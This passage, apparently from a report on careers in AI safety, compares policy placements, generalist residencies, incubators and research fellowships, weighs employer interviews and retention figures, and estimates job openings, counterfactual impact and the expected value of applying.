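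Horizon Institute's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement, says that Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35 in 2026. It also claims a 100% placement rate, which shows that Horizon can find hosts for its fellows. That rate isn't comparable with GovAI's 60%, because Horizon counts jobs that are part of the programme, while GovAI counts jobs people hold a year after their fellowship. The relevant outcome is the share of Horizon fellows who stay in policy, which Horizon describes only as a "large majority".

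For people who aren't ready for a placement, Horizon also runs a nine-month online programme that matches each participant with a mentor. Horizon Institute's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes training on how to work in Congress, think tanks and agencies, and on how participants can test whether such work suits them.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its 15 fellows for 2026 went to members' offices and committees in the House and the Senate. They advise on AI and on other subjects such as data privacy and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. A fellow may therefore spend much of their time on work unrelated to severe harm from AI, but they learn how Congress works and meet staff who may later handle an AI bill.

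The Talos Fellowship in Brussels prepares people for work on EU AI policy and offers placements. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations were asked how newcomers should build their skills, and they named Talos more often than any other programme except BlueDot's courses. They also said that European citizens who understand AI are hard to recruit. Talos may therefore be a better choice than GovAI for an EU citizen who wants to work at the European Commission, though employers' recommendations are weaker evidence than data on where its fellows went on to work.

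Placements also attract political criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objects that a private nonprofit pays people who help make policy, and that many of them later get permanent government jobs. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This balance is good evidence against favouring one party, but not against the worry that donors can choose which experts the government gets for free. Horizon can reply that hosts decide whether to take a fellow, and that offices with small budgets would otherwise have little technical advice.

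### Whether policy papers can replace experience

The best argument for placements is that some knowledge of government is hard to write down. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that the main gap employers see in governance candidates is direct government experience combined with knowledge of policy. It recommends placing trainees in real policy processes, which it describes as far more valuable than isolated projects.

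Its examples support the narrower claim that political timing and how to build trust between people who disagree are much harder to learn by reading than how government is organised. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, but they could learn that from a textbook or GovAI's American course. A researcher can work out which agency should collect data on AI accidents, for example, but someone inside the agency is more likely to know whose support the proposal needs and when to ask for it.

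Employers also seem to accept less experience than the argument for placements might suggest. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. Their examples included legal work, reading widely and contributing to public consultations, none of which requires a government job. A newcomer who can't get a placement could therefore build some of this experience while working elsewhere.

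The evidence covers very few policy employers. MATS Research's 23 interviews were mainly about technical work. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders, and BlueDot spoke to just over ten hiring managers across technical, policy and communications work. Even if nobody took part twice, these sources cover just over 70 people, and perhaps a few dozen at most hire for policy. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) focused on governance but relied on interviews with "a small number" of employers.

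These sources record what employers believe, and none compares the later work of people who had a placement with that of similar people who wrote papers. The claim about tacit knowledge is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a placement adds. Experience in government doesn't replace research either. Duff went to GovAI after a decade in the Foreign Office, presumably because diplomacy had not given him enough time to study AI. Someone who already works in government may gain more from a research fellowship, while a researcher who has never worked there may gain more from a placement or a secondment.

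## Routes for operators and founders, with the Generator Residency as the case

Research and policy organisations also need people who can hire staff, manage budgets, run programmes and start new projects. People in the field often call them generalists. Several programmes for generalists began in 2026, including the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August.

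### The first Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation designed the residency for people who would rather run projects than do research. It paid $6,000 a month and covered housing and travel. Residents worked from Constellation's office, had project budgets, and got advice from people at organisations such as Redwood Research and METR. They spent the first few weeks pitching projects and getting to know the field, then carried out their projects alone or in small groups.

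Sources differ on who the residency is for. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a panel discussion, says it is for early-career generalists. Gen Stream, a London programme for people at an earlier stage, says it is for people who already have experience. Both may be right. One resident was co-president of Stanford's AI safety student group, which is considerable experience in this field but would count for little in most others.

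*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's work. Most projects aimed to recruit, train or match other people. One resident helped organise a weekend for 40 of the world's best debaters to learn about AI safety. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, who typically get no training for the role, and piloted workshops for them. A few residents supported research directly, for example by building software for interviewing AI models about their welfare.

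There is little public information about what followed. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time jobs within 12 months, so they can't judge this until August 2027, and they have published no interim figures. Some projects continued, and in November Larkin listed two programmes that came out of the residency. M3 began as a matching platform for AI security and is now a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. The Longitude DC Intensive is an eight-day course in Washington for technical people who want to move into policy.

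A third project, a shared directory of candidates called Talent Commons, became the first big task of a new team at Kairos. That is weaker evidence of success, because Kairos ran the residency and the resident built the directory there. Kairos calls the first cohort successful and is hiring someone to lead a larger programme.

### Field-building at Astra and MATS

Constellation's Astra Fellowship is an older route. Constellation lists field-building among its subjects, along with technical safety, governance and strategy. However, *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, a spring 2026 call for applications, mentions only an empirical stream and one for strategy and governance. Anyone interested in field-building may want to check whether the next round includes it.

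One Astra field-building fellow had organised groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Astra gave the fellow a mentor, contacts in the Bay Area and six months to learn full-time. The fellow could not imagine entering field-building from outside without a similar opportunity. Few people get one. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Astra and Pathfinder, the programme for university organisers, together lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

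MATS started its own track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, one mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and a lot of freedom. The investors and grantmakers at Halcyon Futures meet fellows for 45 minutes every other week and expect them to build something. One stream is for people with either impressive experience outside AI safety, such as five years at a top consultancy, or a record of running AI safety programmes.

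| Programme | Length | Pay | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | 11 weeks, plus three months for some | $6,000 a month, housing and travel | A list of projects, but no job figures |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month | 80% of the first cohort found full-time AI safety jobs |
| MATS founding and field-building track | 10 weeks, plus 6–12 months for some | $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel | None yet for this track |

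The 80% figure covers everyone in Astra's first cohort, so it is weak evidence about field-builders. The call for applications doesn't explain how Constellation traced the fellows.

### What the jobs involve

| Work | Typical tasks | Knowledge of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Handle contracts, pay, hiring procedures and internal guides | Little for specialists at larger organisations |
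| Programme management | Recruit participants, run each round, help people find jobs afterwards | Usually needed |
| Research management | Support mentors and fellows, plan events, keep projects moving | Disputed |
| Field-building | Find promising people, review applications, start new programmes | Needed |
| Chief of staff | Take on whatever a leader has no time for | Usually needed |

A chief of staff's work depends most on the person they support. One Generator resident worked for the founder of a new organisation and spent most of their time on recruitment, from writing job descriptions to contacting candidates. Another worked for a team leader at Constellation, answering emails, helping to look for a chief executive and writing a worksheet for people about to join AI companies.

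Field-building requires more independent judgement. In a job advertisement, Kairos asks for someone who can recruit mentors, check complex grant proposals and come up with new programmes. To do this well, a person has to know which skills employers are short of and which programmes already teach them. Field-building overlaps a lot with grantmaking, and some people do both.

Finance, law and human resources are the easiest areas to enter from outside. An accountant doesn't need an opinion on interpretability to prepare a nonprofit's accounts. But at a small organisation, the same person may also choose speakers or answer applicants' questions, so operations staff usually need some familiarity with the field.

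Employers disagree about how long it takes to acquire that familiarity. Some think a research manager needs a background close to research. Others say a senior professional can learn enough in weeks, whereas good judgement about managing people takes years. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions and was very pleased with the result. MATS also employs research managers from unrelated careers. These cases show that outsiders can succeed, but employers rarely describe hires that went badly.

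### Why posts stay empty despite hundreds of applicants

Employers say they struggle to fill generalist jobs, even though advertisements for them can attract hundreds of applicants. Drawing on their own hiring and anecdotes from other organisations, Kairos and Constellation report that often no more than five applicants meet the core requirements, while research posts attract dozens who do. These requirements include general competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of the field, and few applicants seem to have all three.

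One explanation is that few candidates have both experience and commitment. Employers say they have to choose between young people who care about AI risk and experienced managers who don't. The evidence comes mainly from unpublished data, five interviews with senior operations staff, and a separate round of interviews in 2026. For the 2026 round, interviewers approached about 20 organisations and reported on seven conversations and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance groups. One participant, who led a small research organisation, said hiring generalists was not among its main problems. The organisation had filled its last operations vacancy through a referral.

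Hiring through personal contacts may also be part of the problem. Nearly everyone in that round indicated that organisations usually hire people they already know or people recommended to them. An outsider may care about AI risk but not know the field's vocabulary, and an employer can mistake this for a lack of commitment. Some employers put commitment first, while others put professional skill first and assume that anyone willing to apply cares enough. An applicant can therefore be qualified at one organisation and unqualified at another, so some of the apparent shortage may come from how employers screen people.

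It is hard to tell whether referrals cause the shortage or result from it. An employer who has read 300 poor applications has a good reason to ask friends for names next time. Language models have made this worse by letting people apply with little effort and making written answers less informative.

The third explanation is that fellowships train too many researchers and too few generalists. Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other work, with around 300 fellows. They also estimate that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred in other roles, so the number of fellows per existing job is roughly similar for both groups. The difference in fellow numbers matters only if demand for generalists is growing faster than demand for researchers, or if the 300 are learning the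 wrong things. Both are possible, since the 300 are spread over many kinds of job. Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to stress the gap, because they were announcing a programme to fill it.

Employers could test these explanations cheaply. Most people in the 2026 interviews who hired for operations relied on work tests, in which applicants do tasks like those in the job. An employer could give a paid test to a random sample of the people it would normally reject based on their written applications. If many did well, the problem would be in the screening.

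Talent Commons addresses the reliance on contacts more directly. With candidates' consent, programmes and employers share information about their applicants, which other organisations can search. This would help employers find good candidates who narrowly missed a job elsewhere. One organisation's mistaken assessment could also reach many employers. Kairos says candidates will always be able to see everything on their profile and leave the system, which should make mistakes easier to catch.

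Hiring may not solve some operational problems. One interviewee pointed to missing procedures and records, which mean that an organisation loses what people know when they leave. A new operations manager would then have to work everything out from scratch.

### Help for people in mid-career

An experienced manager who wants to enter the field often knows nobody in it, and may have to accept a lower salary or explain an unusual move to future employers. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise people in this position and organise career events. Impact Academy has run fellowships that place technically skilled people in safety organisations.

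There is little public evidence of how much difference these services make. A service with more suitable applicants than places could find out by choosing among them at random and, two years later, comparing the careers of those it accepted with those it turned away.

Two Generator residents planned a shorter option for September 2026, the Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in Berkeley for people with experience in areas such as government, law and finance. It was to include talks, individual conversations and continued support afterwards. Kairos also plans workshops for people in mid-career. It believes short in-person events are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to work on it full-time, though it gives no figures to support this.

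Some people make the move without such a service. Joping Chai worked for the consultancy BCG X, the shopping company Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research. Applicants with nonprofit experience may benefit from mentioning it. One interviewee with a lot of direct hiring experience considered it the best sign that someone would do well in operations, because nonprofits have funding cycles and legal duties that commercial firms don't.

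Pay may be less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least at well-funded organisations. Kairos offers generalists a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by autumn, and wanted 18 by the end of the year. One reader of its announcement warned that it might be spreading itself too thin, and another said it should be ready to dismiss people if it grew too quickly.

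### How new organisations start

MATS, a research fellowship, lists Apollo Research among the organisations its alumni founded. A fellowship can give a founder time to develop an idea, potential colleagues, and a mentor who can recommend the founder to funders. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni are founders, but it counts only start-ups that are still active, so the figure doesn't show how often founders fail.

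This route works less well for people who don't do research, because the fellowships that build a founder's reputation mostly reject them. Incubators, which help people start organisations, can offer another way in. They include Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the programmes in the table below.

| Programme | What founders get | Intended founders |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Entrepreneur-in-Residence | A year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding | People with a project in AI governance or safety |
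| Constellation Incubator | Office space, an adviser and introductions to funders | Three to six founding teams at a time |
| MATS Residency, incubation track | A salary of $155,000–$285,000 a year and computing | Researchers with their own long-term agenda |
| Kairos Labs, from early 2027 | Close practical support | Founders of non-technical projects who know the field well |

GovAI's programme has the clearest published terms. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) describes how it works:

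1. A founder sends an expression of interest at any time. GovAI aims to reply to promising ones within two weeks and to decide within six weeks of the first conversation.
2. The founder joins GovAI on a salary, typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington.
3. Partner funders provide the seed money to test the idea, while GovAI's staff give feedback and introduce possible co-founders.
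4. For a nonprofit, GovAI can help find a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles payroll, accounts and legal duties while the new one gets set up.
5. By the end of the year the founder launches the project, either independently or inside an existing organisation, or decides not to.

GovAI takes no stake in the result and considers a decision not to launch a good outcome. Founders can therefore abandon a weak idea more easily, since they have a salary either way. The seed money would pay for about one employee for a year at the salaries Kairos offers, so a founder who wants a larger team has to find other funders quickly.

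### Whether the field undervalues founders

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that researchers get more status and often better pay than people who build organisations. He also thinks funders have discouraged young organisations from growing. At MATS, applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from fellows even faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. New organisations could employ more of these people. Kidd says that he is a founder himself and would like more evidence for some of his claims.

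One reader added that founders are harder to replace than employees. An established organisation that loses a candidate can usually hire the next best one, but a new organisation might never exist without its founder.

Kidd's critics mostly agree that the field could use more good founders, but they object to encouraging inexperienced people to start organisations. An ordinary company soon finds out whether customers want its product, while a safety nonprofit can satisfy its funders for years without reducing any risk. Its founder therefore needs an unusually good understanding of which problems matter. One participant in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* recommended working in the field first, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone reasonably asked whether Apollo had one when it started.

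Founders who recruit many people can also do harm on a larger scale. Another participant had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. This person's clearest effect was that someone left a job outside machine learning to work on making models more capable at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but took the case as a warning about influencing careers after a short conversation.

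Another critic expects many young founders to end up selling AI companies training environments that are only loosely connected to safety. GovAI presents Trajectory Labs, which its alumni founded, as a success. The company builds safety evaluations and reinforcement learning environments for frontier companies. Anthropic's trouble with faulty environments suggests that supplying sound ones could prevent real misbehaviour, but it could also help a company train more capable models. Kidd replied to the critic that he knew of only two such start-ups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic expected many more to follow, because the business had only recently become profitable.

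The dispute is hard to settle because nobody publishes a reliable count of how many safety organisations start each year and how many fail. Most technical organisations in the LessWrong list date from 2021 or later, so low status has not stopped people from founding them. Several programmes in the table are newer than Kidd's essay and address part of the objection by giving founders experienced advisers.

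What new organisations work on probably matters more than how many there are. One commenter saw little point in starting a fifth evaluations company when other problems have nobody working on them. GovAI's suggestions for founders include a version of TechCongress for countries outside the United States, and a group that would place security engineers in hospitals and water systems that can't afford their own.

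## How the routes compare, and what is known about whether they work

The five entry routes suit people at different stages, so a newcomer may use several in turn. The table compares the main example of each route. Selectivity means the share of applicants who got an offer.

| Route | Intended entrant | Length | Selectivity | Typical output | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time course (BlueDot) | Beginners | 25–30 hours | 76% in 2022 | Certificate | Fair: staff traced one cohort after two years and explained how |
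| Research fellowship (MATS) | People with research experience | 10–12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | 5.7% in summer 2026 | Paper, report or post | Weak to fair: surveys with many missing answers, and headline claims without a method |
| Engineering fellowship (Anthropic) | Technical professionals | 4 months | Not published | Paper, often with software | Weak: the company counts its own hires |
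| Policy fellowship (GovAI) | Students to mid-career professionals | 12 weeks | About 2.8% in London in winter 2026, from a second-hand report | Report, article or opinion piece | Weak: a percentage without the number of people behind it |
| Generalist residency (Generator) | Early-career organisers and managers | 11 weeks | Not published | A project | None yet |

### What employers say they need

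In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organisations told him they lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so extra money does not automatically create places for beginners. Organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision from the start, which leaves beginners with few places to learn how. A few large organisations could supervise more people but had internal limits on how many they could hire.

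Employers for whom a hiring mistake would be serious rely heavily on people they trust. The strongest evidence for an applicant was having worked directly with the employer, or a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement the employer knew. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, in the words of one remark in the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship gives newcomers a mentor whose opinion employers value, which may help them get a job as much as anything they learn.

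Employers disagreed about how to get better evidence. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

AI tools are making a first job harder to get. Experienced engineers notice and correct a coding agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept them, and someone has to rewrite the code later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

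*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews from 2026, describes similar caution. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One had received 670 applications for one job. A hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage, many more than the handful of qualified applicants that Kairos and Constellation describe for generalist jobs. Relying on trusted references also puts people from other fields at a disadvantage. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety.

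### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts the people employers want into three types, which it introduced in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a report on 31 interviews from 2024:

- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and develop an existing research agenda.
- **Connectors** create new agendas.
- **Amplifiers** help other people's research along by managing projects, coordinating organisations or turning findings into action.

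In 2024 the large AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Technical employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. Chen and colleagues' test of automated researchers supports part of this prediction, because their agents did well at the kind of work Iterators do.

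If employers are right, short fellowships have a problem, because a fellow who spends 12 weeks on a mentor's idea gets good practice as an Iterator but little as a Connector. Longer extensions help, as do streams that let fellows choose their own question. Demand for Amplifiers is also growing, though most research fellowships select for other skills.

These are predictions by a small number of people. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to few governance employers and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It does not report how many interviewees held each view. Employers can explain why they reject people but rarely see what those people could have done. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter for hiring.

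One reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 predictions. Teichman replied that nobody had done so formally, but that the three types still seemed sound to him. A two-year forecast about Connectors is too weak a basis for choosing a career. The evidence for a shortage of supervisors is stronger, because employers were describing a problem they already had.

### More fellows than new jobs

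Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to take part in research fellowships in 2026. The figures in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give a rough idea of how many jobs might be waiting for them. It estimates 600 technical FTEs, growing by 21% a year, and 500 non-technical FTEs, growing by about 30%:

600 × 0.21 + 500 × 0.30 = 126 + 150 = 276

That is about 275 additional jobs a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. The real gap is probably smaller.

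The headcount misses many academics and some company staff. If the true number is twice the headcount and grows at the same rate, the field adds 550 jobs a year.

The field may grow faster than it did in the years the growth rates cover, because it now has more money. Coefficient Giving expected to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. But organisations will need time to spend it, and the shortage of supervisors will slow some of them down.

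The 275 jobs are a net increase, so they don't count hires who replace people leaving the field. Moves between safety organisations don't change the total, because each fills one vacancy and opens another.

The table adds these corrections one at a time. The 50% growth rate and 10% departure rate are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for 2026.

| Assumption | Openings a year |
|---|---|
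| Published headcount and growth rates | About 275 |
| Twice the headcount | About 550 |
| Twice the headcount, growing by 50% a year | About 1,100 |
| The same, with 10% of staff leaving the field each year | About 1,320 |

The number of fellows looking for work is also lower than 2,000 to 2,500. MATS (2026) now plans three rounds a year, or about 360 fellows if each round is as large as the one in summer 2026. Most other full-time fellowships are smaller. A total above 2,000 therefore probably includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, which expected to accept well over 500 people in one round. Many part-time participants are students or already have jobs, and won't need a new job that year.

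Some people also take more than one fellowship, so the number of places is higher than the number of people.

### Where 647 fellows went

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides the best evidence on repeat fellowships. Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine competitive programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos, and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 had done both. The true figures are probably higher, because people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

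Clay thinks it inefficient that 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship, since all nine programmes are meant to lead to a job. A reader replied that some people need six months to change career instead of three. The differences between programmes fit this explanation, as 20% of ERA's alumni did another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's. Most MATS fellows get an extension, so they probably have less need of a second programme.

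Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. This is close to the figure MATS reports for its own alumni, though several readers were surprised by how high it was. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged who counted as working in the field without a formal definition. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. If Clay counted them as working in AI safety, the estimate is too high.

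A larger problem is that Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The data include 218 of the roughly 450 people MATS had trained by the end of 2025 and 67 of the 129 alumni Pivotal reports, about half in each case. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to mention a safety fellowship, so the missing half probably stayed in the field less often. If none of them had stayed, the overall share who stayed would be about 40%. The true share is very likely between that and the share found in the data.

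### Can the 80% be right?

Clay's 80% is hard to reconcile with the LessWrong count of the field. If Clay found half the alumni of all nine programmes, those programmes have trained about 1,300 people, and 80% of them would be more than 1,000. The LessWrong count has only about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025, including those who joined before these fellowships existed or never did one. That count is probably too low, and Clay's 80% probably includes people it misses, such as independent researchers and doctoral students.

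The 80% can also be checked against the number of openings. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed in the field, 1,600 to 2,000 people would need jobs, about six to seven times the 275 available. Deducting repeat fellows lowers that total a little, and accounting for part-time programmes lowers it more, because far fewer of their participants go straight into safety jobs. Kairos has traced at most 13% of its participants to full-time roles at core organisations. If half of 2,000 fellows are part-time, and 13% of them need jobs compared with 80% of the full-time fellows, the total falls to 930.

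The most generous line of the table has enough openings for 930 people, with about 400 left for everyone hired some other way, but the line with 550 openings has too few for those 930. Clay's 80% may therefore be about right for past alumni of selective full-time programmes, but it is a poor forecast for everyone finishing a fellowship in 2026.

### Fellows who join AI companies in other jobs

In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, now work for frontier companies and are not explicitly on a safety team. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1.4% of respondents said they worked on making AI more capable.

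These two figures measure different things. Clay's 30 people could include lawyers and security engineers as well as researchers who train more powerful models. The reader thought judging a fellowship's net effect required a breakdown by company and role, but nobody has published one. Some of the 30 might have joined an AI company without a fellowship, perhaps sooner.

Even a few such cases matter to someone who believes that faster AI development is dangerous, because one very productive capabilities researcher could offset the work of several safety researchers. Someone who thinks these companies benefit from employees who understand the risks, whatever their job, would be less worried. Clay's figure can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that such cases are more than isolated anecdotes.

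### Why retention is not impact

A programme can have excellent retention and make little difference, because many of its participants would have entered the field anyway. The number of people it adds is:

people added = fellows who stay − fellows who would have entered anyway

Suppose 100 people do a fellowship and 80 of them stay in AI safety. The table shows how much the fellowship's effect depends on what they would otherwise have done. The last column assumes a cost of $27,000 per fellow, which is what MATS provided in stipend and computing in summer 2026.

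| Would have entered anyway | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | $54,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $135,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $540,000 |

Retention is 80% in all three rows, but the cost per person added differs by a factor of ten. The real costs are higher in every row, because the $27,000 leaves out housing, staff and the extensions that most fellows take.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. One clue comes from BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, in which 81% of the people who later entered the field had already planned to. If the same share applied to the 80 fellows who stay, 65 would have entered anyway and the fellowship would have added 15. But people who plan to enter a field don't always manage it, so 15 may be too low.

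However, competitive fellowships select people who are already well qualified. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests that the median person on a paid, full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or something comparable. This estimate is anecdotal, and several programmes accept people with much weaker research records. If it is roughly right, many fellows had a good chance of finding research work without the fellowship. A programme that becomes more selective will probably have better retention, but may add fewer people who would not have entered the field anyway.

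The calculation also leaves out benefits to people who would have entered the field anyway. If a fellowship gets 60 such people in six months earlier, it adds 30 years of work. It may also make them better researchers or lead them to more useful problems. A fellowship could therefore do more good than the number of people it adds suggests, but retention figures don't measure these benefits either.

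### When several programmes count the same person

A student who takes a BlueDot course, does a SPAR project and then joins MATS may have needed all three to get a job. Each programme could then truthfully say that she would not have entered the field without it, and adding up their claims would count her three times. Such paths are common enough to matter. Clay found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR and another 13 between GovAI and ERA.

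Competition for jobs creates a second complication. If an organisation hires a fellow for its only vacancy, the fellowship has changed that fellow's career. But the organisation might otherwise have hired someone else, so the field may have gained a better employee but not an additional one. This will happen more often when there are more fellows for each job.

When a fellowship prepares someone for a job that the employer would otherwise have left empty, the field gains a whole extra person. Fellowships therefore probably add the most people in the roles that employers find hardest to fill. Training more people who can supervise others would help most, since each supervisor also makes room for several juniors.

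### What each success costs

A few programmes publish enough to estimate the cost per participant who gets the intended result, though these estimates don't account for people who would have got it anyway. A four-month Anthropic fellowship costs about $127,000, at $3,850 a week plus $15,000 a month for computing. If Anthropic hires 35% of its fellows, it spends about $360,000 for each one it hires. GovAI pays its London fellows a £12,000 stipend, which comes to £20,000 for each fellow in a longer-term governance job a year later, if the share who have one is still 60%. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 a student, or about £1,200 for each student BlueDot found working in the field.

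These figures don't show that a course is a better investment than a fellowship. BlueDot's £440 is closer to a full cost, while the figures for Anthropic and GovAI leave out staff and offices. Anthropic's spending also pays for research that may be worth the money even if the fellow goes elsewhere. And many BlueDot graduates needed a fellowship afterwards, which other organisations paid for.

The only estimates of the cost per person added are rough ones for two cheap part-time programmes, BlueDot (£7,500) and AI Safety Camp ($12,000 to $30,000). There are none for the full-time fellowships in the first table.

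### The study nobody has published

The most direct way to find out what people would have done without a programme is to follow applicants who almost got in, since they resemble those who were accepted. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any comparison group, matched or randomised. It estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

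According to the audit, every programme that discusses its counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) asks participants for their opinion. BlueDot's study is a partial exception, because it also used participants' original applications. The audit is sympathetic to the programmes, which are mostly small and busy and have no staff trained in evaluation.

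A first study could compare the 126 people MATS made offers to in summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in AI safety two years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34. That would be enough to conclude that the two groups' careers differed, but not to say precisely by how much.

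A smaller effect would take longer to detect. If 75% of the waiting list had entered the field anyway, the interval for one round would run from about −8 to 18 percentage points. MATS would need to combine roughly seven rounds of applicants before the interval excluded zero, which would take a little over two years at three rounds a year. Each round would also lose some of its comparison group, because some people on the waiting list later get a place.

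People on a waiting list are also slightly weaker applicants on average, so comparing participants with them would make the programme look better than it is. MATS could avoid this by choosing at random among applicants whom mentors rate equally. Mentors might object to giving up some of their choice, but they would lose little, because the analysis of MATS's own selection found that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

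Rejected applicants also keep applying, both to MATS and to other fellowships. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or about 26%, had applied to MATS before. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former fellow recalls applying to every open fellowship and being rejected several times before getting an offer from MATS. If MATS had also rejected this applicant, another programme might have made an offer. A study of near misses would therefore compare MATS with the applicants' next-best option, which may be another fellowship. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether MATS should have more places, but it would underestimate the combined effect of fellowships.

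Yale EA, an effective altruism group, had the same gap in its evidence on a student fellowship. After two years, it found that interview scores did not predict how involved its fellows later became. It had not measured involvement among the people it rejected, and argued that the comparison would make little sense because rejection itself discourages people. That is a fair warning about how to interpret such a study, but a programme should also want to know whether rejected applicants become discouraged and leave the field. The group then happened to admit everyone it interviewed one autumn, which gave it a chance to see how people with low scores turned out.

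### Whether an application is worth the time

Most applicants to competitive fellowships get a rejection, so they need to decide how many applications to send. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats each application as a bet and provides a calculator. Its results follow from this formula:

expected value = P × (F + I − A) + V − C

P is the chance of acceptance. F is the stipend plus the value of travel, accommodation and meals. I is the fellowship's other value to the applicant, such as contacts or the chance to reduce a serious risk. A is what the applicant would earn otherwise. V is the value of learning from the application, which Pivotal sets at £10, and C is the cost of the time spent applying.

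One of Pivotal's examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of acceptance. The fellowship provides £7,500 and has £10,000 of other value to them, but they would give up £16,000 in salary. They spend three hours on the application and value their time at £60 an hour. The result is:

0.10 × (£7,500 + £10,000 − £16,000) + £10 − £180 = −£20

The application is just short of being worthwhile. The result rises to +£40 if the applicant finishes it in two hours instead of three, and it also turns positive if they value the contacts and the chance to do good at a little over £10,200 instead of £10,000. Few people could say which of those two values is right for them, so the calculator can't settle a close case. It is more useful for showing which inputs matter most. For this applicant, the salary they would give up matters much more than an extra hour on the form.

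Pivotal worries that good candidates see a 3.5% acceptance rate and don't apply, although their own chance may be much higher. An applicant replied that the average may also overstate most people's chances, because a few exceptional people could have a very good chance and most others almost none. With a 1% chance instead of 10%, the professional in the example would lose £155 by applying. The applicant also pointed out that the time job-seekers spend applying often comes out of another application rather than free time, and that repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal answers that people who hate applying can put a higher price on their time. At £200 an hour, the professional would lose £440.

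The calculator covers one person at a time, but each application also slightly lowers everyone else's chances. At an acceptance rate of 3.5%, Pivotal gets about 29 applications for each place. It estimates that most people need two to four hours to apply, so applicants together spend 57 to 114 hours for every fellow it accepts, compared with about 360 hours for the fellowship itself. Some of the application time isn't wasted, since applicants can reuse their answers elsewhere, but the total is substantial and no programme includes it in its accounts.

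Job applications can take even more time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one post, a total of 2,000 hours. Even if 90% of the applications were careless and written by AI, the rest would still take 200 hours of serious work. These figures are illustrative and cover only one stage of an application. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

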